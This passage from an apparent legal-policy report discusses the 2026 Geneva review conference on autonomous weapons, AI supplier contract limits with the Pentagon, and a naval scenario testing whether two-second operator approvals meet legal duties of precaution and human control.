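The experts' report went to the treaty's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. States gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument but did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist reports that states put off deciding whether the instrument will be binding until the drafting is finished.

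Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority of states backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening of the same week, all its working parts were in brackets, which marked them as disputed. During the last night, supporters gave way first on the form of the agreement and then on whether it would be binding at all. At about two in the morning the text still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three they were gone. States finally agreed on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold writes for an organisation that supports new law on these weapons, but the conclusion that Russia and the United States each keep a veto over binding rules follows from the consensus rule.

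Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. The United States preferred voluntary norms. According to the Lieber Institute, the US delegation had rejected the term "human control" in March and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The United States argues that the law already requires human judgement where it matters, and that no single threshold could suit every weapon and mission.

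The argument against a single threshold is sound for ships, because the time to decide may be a minute for one slow missile and less than two seconds for each of eight fast ones. It is a weaker objection to the drafts, because "context-appropriate" is as flexible as "appropriate". The real disagreement seems to be over the word "control" and whether other states could hold a navy to it.

Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* halfway through the conference. The title slightly overstates the result, since Jurist describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. Even a group that large had no means of outvoting the two countries. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and again called for binding rules. The Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference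 called the outcome a significant step forward. States that want a treaty sooner would have to negotiate it elsewhere, probably without the countries whose weapons concern them most.

### A supplier's limit on autonomous weapons

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the US military use its language models for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon would not accept such a restriction in a contract and insisted on "any lawful use", according to the Lieber Institute. OpenAI's later agreement with the Pentagon referred to the department's existing policy on human control.

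The wording of the contracts matters because the law does not require a person to approve each shot. If a supplier permits any lawful use, only department policy requires approval, and the department can rewrite that policy. A contract term requiring approval would have stayed in force if the policy changed. But it would have been an odd way to decide who approves fire, because a software company would have set a limit that neither Congress nor any treaty has set.

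Villar objects to Anthropic's position for a different reason. She argues that refusing only fully autonomous weapons suggests that a person's approval is the main safeguard, but approval may mean little if software has already turned the data into a list of targets. Her objection applies directly to a combat information centre, where an Anthropic model could have ranked the tracks and recommended the shot within the company's policy, as long as a person pressed the button.

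In June the government extended its position to all suppliers. President Trump's memorandum also orders an end to contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

### A ship whose operator approves everything in two seconds

If an operator approves every prompt to fire within two seconds of it appearing, the lawfulness of those approvals depends first on how much time the operator had. The table uses the earlier assumptions about the interceptor's speed and the distance at which it must hit.

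| Situation | Time available for each decision | Share of it that the operator uses |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown aircraft, 40 km away at 250 m/s | 134 s | 1.5% |
| One missile at 850 m/s | 11 s | 18% |
| Four such missiles together | 2.8 s | About 70% |
| Eight such missiles together | 1.4 s | More than all of it |

An operator facing four missiles could hardly do more, and the ship probably complies with the duty to take precautions. This assumes the captain had earlier done what was feasible, such as finding out which airliners were due and keeping the ship away from their routes. Against eight missiles, two seconds is too slow to stop them all, and a captain might reasonably switch to automatic fire.

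With the unknown aircraft, the operator leaves 132 seconds unused. In that time the crew could try another radio frequency, ask another ship, or see whether the aircraft was climbing. If nobody had done these checks before the prompt appeared, the attack would very likely breach the law, because further verification was plainly feasible. If the rest of the watch had spent five minutes identifying the aircraft, the operator would only be carrying out a properly considered order, and two seconds would be enough. The law applies to everyone who plans, decides on or carries out the attack, so an investigator would need to know who did the checking.

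The duty to cancel also continues after the operator presses the button. An interceptor averaging 900 m/s would take about 35 seconds to reach that aircraft. If an airliner's code appeared on the screen ten seconds after launch, the crew would have to destroy the interceptor if they could. An operator who had already moved on to the next prompt might not notice the code.

A record of only two-second approvals would also be a problem for the captain. Mako and Al-Thani describe reports that Israeli officers in Gaza spent about 20 seconds on each person the Lavender system listed as a target, and often served as "little more than a rubber stamp". Some naval targets are much easier to judge than a person's status in a city, so the times are not directly comparable. But a captain who knows that an operator approves everything can no longer count that operator as a precaution, and must have targets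 checked at another point in the process.

The ship's equipment would probably comply with Directive 3000.09, because the controls allow the operator to exercise judgement, whether or not the operator does so. The operator's conduct is harder to defend, since the directive requires appropriate care. The US phrase from Geneva leads to the same conclusion, because an operator who trusts the machine completely may be acting in good faith but is not taking care.

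Because a person formally selects each target with the two-second button press, the weapon also counts as semi-autonomous and avoids the senior review for autonomous weapons. This makes little difference for a ship's self-defence, since the automatic mode is exempt too. It matters a great deal for a weapon that searches for and attacks other ships, because a navy could avoid the review by adding a button that someone always presses.

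The Geneva definition has a similar gap. It excludes any system that cannot fire without an operator's press, however little thought the operator gives the press, so the paragraphs on human control would not apply. The deleted clause on human review of AI-selected targets addressed this kind of operator more directly, but it would have needed to define "review", or the operator could have satisfied it in two seconds.
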